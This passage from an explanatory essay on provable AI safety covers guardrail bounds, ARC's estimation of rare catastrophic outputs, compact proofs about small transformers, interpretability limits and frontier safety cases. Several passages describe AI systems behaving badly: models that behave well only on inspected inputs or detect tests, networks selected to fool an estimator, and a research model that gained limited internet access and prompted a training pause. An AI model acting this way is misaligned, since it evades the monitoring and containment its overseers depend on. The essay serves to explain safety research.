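To decide when it can dismiss a theory, the predictor needs a limit on how likely a true theory's probability is to fall far by chance. If one of the theories is true, the chance that its probability ever drops below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. The reasoning is the same as for the reactor. The ratio of the true theory's prior to its current probability starts at 1, and its expected value never increases, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

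If the true theory had a prior of at least 10% and the designer accepts a 5% risk of being misled, the predictor can ignore any theory whose probability is below 0.5%. Theory C is still above that threshold, so the bound on harm is 50% and a guardrail would block the action. When additional data push C below 0.5%, the bound falls to 1%.

The result holds only if the predictor considers the true theory or one that makes the same predictions. It also weakens as the number of theories grows. If the true theory's prior is only one in a billion, the threshold falls to one in 20 billion. Any outlandish theory with a probability above that level can then block an action, so the predictor might permit almost nothing. In practice, the predictor would also be a neural network that only approximates these probabilities, and the theorem does not cover its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues left open how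 to build practical guardrails.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, studies the network's own computation. Its plan starts with a detector that marks each output as catastrophic or harmless. ARC aims to estimate how often the network produces catastrophic outputs, even if they are too rare to appear in any test, and then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

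Knowing how a network is structured can make the probability of a rare catastrophe much easier to estimate. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds in one run in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes about three million runs, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

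ARC does not expect people to understand the structure of real networks. It wants to write the explanation in a formal language, and the explanation could be as long as the weights and just as incomprehensible. A program called an estimator would read it and calculate the answer.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is possible for every kind of network. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, for any weights there is an explanation, not much longer than the weights, that lets an estimator do the following:

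- finish in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times;
- achieve a squared error no larger than that of sampling;
- reason "mechanistically", from the network's structure.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC's actual version fixes part of the input at random and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over those random choices, since a short explanation cannot list an answer for every choice.

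ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs tried. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for those hundred inputs, until it was given an explanation of why the others should also produce 1. ARC wants this strictness because a deceptive model might behave well only on the inputs people check.

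Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to estimate the rate of rare failures. If a network fails once in a billion runs, an estimate as accurate as one from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 300 times the true rate. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure that the estimator can exploit.

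So far, the results concern networks and problems with little structure. One problem is to estimate how often a random direction points to the correct side of all of several randomly chosen planes. For two planes whose perpendiculars are 60 degrees apart, geometry gives exactly one third, without sampling any directions. No such simple formula exists for many planes, so ARC's algorithm adds one plane at a time and approximates the result with a polynomial. The algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice. Some variants estimate how often random logical conditions hold, and others estimate the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity similar to its determinant.

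ARC has also developed a method for networks with random weights. It starts from the statistics of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and more complicated correlations for each layer in turn. For example, if the input to a rectified linear unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random runs would estimate this only to within about 0.006. An ARC researcher later wrote in an overview that the method is more efficient than sampling, on average over random weights.

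ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on one narrow case of trained networks, those with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. In the overview, ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

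Cryptography may make the task impossible for some finished networks. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms. If this takes as much computation as training itself, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

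Even if all of this worked, it would produce an estimate rather than a certificate. Training a network to lower the estimate could also select for networks on which the estimator is wrong, just as a search for antenna designs can exploit errors in the simulator. ARC recognises that the estimator would have to remain accurate under such training.

### What to prove, and at what cost

All three proposals need a definition of harm, which nobody has for a general-purpose AI system. The ARC overview calls this the most neglected part of the group's agenda. Safeguarded AI avoids this problem by working on narrower tasks. A specification might limit the probability of a particular harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing. Ammann also wants research on how people with different attitudes to risk could agree on such limits. Narrowing the task is a reasonable answer for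 an energy grid or a firewall, but it does not help much with an assistant that gives advice on any subject, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

A correct proof can also rest on a world model that leaves out something important. In the reactor example, the model lets the temperature fall indefinitely. Suppose the real reactor has a heater that keeps the temperature from dropping more than 10 degrees below the limit. The temperature can then no longer drift away to safety, so it is certain to reach the limit eventually, after about four days on average.

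Supporters reply that engineers can check the world model while the system runs. A monitor would notice that the reactor never drops below a certain temperature over several days, which is very unlikely according to the model, and a backup controller could take over. Ammann includes both in the programme's plans, and ARIA is funding mathematics for models whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. Monitoring helps only if it detects the mismatch before harm occurs and the backup controller is safe in the situation the model left out.

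The labor required used to be the most practical objection to formal proof. The proof for seL4 took roughly 20 person-years for about 9,000 lines of code. AI has weakened this objection considerably, because a language model can search for proofs at a scale no human team could manage. The Xena blog reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the mathematical papers OpenAI had released the previous month came with machine-checkable proof code.

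But as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the world model become the weakest parts of the argument. Ammann writes that trust then rests mostly on these documents, so people will need to examine them carefully. If an AI system drafts them too, the proof checker will not catch a mistake or a deliberate omission in them. She accepts that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

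AI is also unlikely to make every proof short, since verifying a trained network is NP-complete in the worst case.

### Short proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how the length of a proof of a network's performance depends on understanding the network. The ARC-funded project used very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Each read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy across the 16.8 million possible inputs.

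The networks were simple enough to reverse-engineer. In a transformer, attention determines how much each input contributes to the answer. These networks gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 received about 77% of the attention when the only other input was 49. They then copied whatever they attended to. The order of the inputs made almost no difference, and neither did a more direct path from the last number to the answer.

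The researchers wrote 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on a network's accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the limit. The most obvious strategy is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network's internals, but the number of operations grows exponentially with the length of the input.

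Another strategy needs much less computation and uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If a network gives correct outputs on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also do so on inputs that mix them. The proof therefore has to cover combinations of three numbers rather than four, with the worst case assumed for their order.

Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three by examining parts of the network separately and assuming worst-case behavior for everything unexplained. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

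| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Examine parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 4 million | 28.4% |
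| Simplify the direct route instead | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Separating out averages helps when two parts of the network depend on the same number. Suppose one part contributes −10 if that number is 5 and nothing if it is 6, while the other does the reverse. The total is −10 either way, but adding the worst case for each part gives −20, because that treats the number as both 5 and 6. The researchers knew from their analysis that some parts varied mainly with one number, so they could move most of that variation into a single calculation. In the table, this doubles the guaranteed accuracy for about the same number of operations.

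Understanding the network therefore recovered much, but not all, of what the shorter proofs had lost. The closer a network's attention came to the simple pattern in the explanation, the better the guarantee tended to be, even for proofs of the same length.

The remaining loss came largely from small irregularities that nobody could explain. The main pattern in the attention scores was about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring everything else did little damage. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the errors combining in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

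The same thing happens when we add up a hundred errors, each of size 1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. The total is typically about 10, but a proof that uses no information about their signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in a neural network. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, as ARC has done.

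The experiment is small, and the researchers call some of its correlations only suggestive. The proofs also had little practical value for measuring average accuracy, because running a network on 10,000 random inputs would have measured it to within about a tenth of a percentage point, though without certainty. But in this experiment, compressing the proofs without understanding the network gave weak guarantees or none, and this problem is likely to be worse in larger networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can run them all, and a proof about a language model's behaviour on every prompt would have to be extremely compressed.

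### How far understanding has come

Researchers are still far from understanding large networks in enough detail for such proofs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, and found that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. Many methods also scale poorly. One of the more detailed methods can require thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

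Explanations can be wrong even for tiny networks. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks had learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. Another team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability cannot guarantee safety by itself and should be one safeguard among several.

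In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from seeking complete explanations of neural networks. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but had found this difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

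Partial understanding is already useful. Anthropic builds monitors for models in use from tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out reasoning that people could read. Like the search for trapping sets in error-correcting codes, such a monitor looks for particular signs of trouble and does not require an account of every part.

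### Restricting how a system is built

If proofs about finished networks need understanding that nobody has, designers could build networks that are easier to prove things about. In computer security, people usually make a complex system secure by restricting how they build it, rather than building it in any way that works and trying to prove it safe afterwards.

Programs that always stop are a simple example. If every loop in a program runs a fixed number of times, the program obviously stops. Without that restriction, even a short program can be far harder to analyse. One such program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that it stops for every starting number. But computers have checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, so the program is sure to stop if its starting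 numbers are limited to 64 bits.

On this view, developers should restrict training so that it can produce only networks with a provable property, instead of training as usual and then trying to certify billions of weights. For example, Donti and colleagues added a final layer to their controllers, and no choice of weights can violate that layer's guarantee. Gross and colleagues had a much harder task, because the property they had to prove depended on what each network had learned.

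The main objection is that restrictions can remove the abilities that make learned systems worth using. Researchers spent decades encoding knowledge by hand in explicit rules, which were easier to inspect, but learned systems overtook these hand-built ones on tasks such as recognising speech and images. Supporters can answer that a restriction could apply only to which actions a system can take, or to how it uses its predictions to choose among them, even if much of its knowledge stays unreadable. Engineers can already restrict a controller's actions when they have a known model of the system it controls. To restrict how a system uses its predictions, designers would have to keep prediction separate from choice, whereas a language model mixes both in the same weights.

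### The safety cases companies use today

Companies that train frontier models currently restrict a model's surroundings more than the model itself. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries.

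OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the measures in place by November. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI reviews each model before employees can use it and again before release, and monitors its behaviour afterwards.

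A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, including test results, containment, monitoring and past incidents, so it does not require a complete specification of good behaviour or an explanation of the network. However, its conclusion is a judgement that reasonable experts could dispute, and much of the evidence comes from tests that a capable model might detect. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

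Formal proofs could strengthen parts of these arguments. The software that isolates a model from the internet has a fairly precise specification, and engineers can design it to be verified, as they did with seL4. A proof that data can leave only through an approved channel would hold regardless of what the model had learned, provided the hardware behaved as the proof assumed. The proof would not cover what the model wrote to people through that channel.
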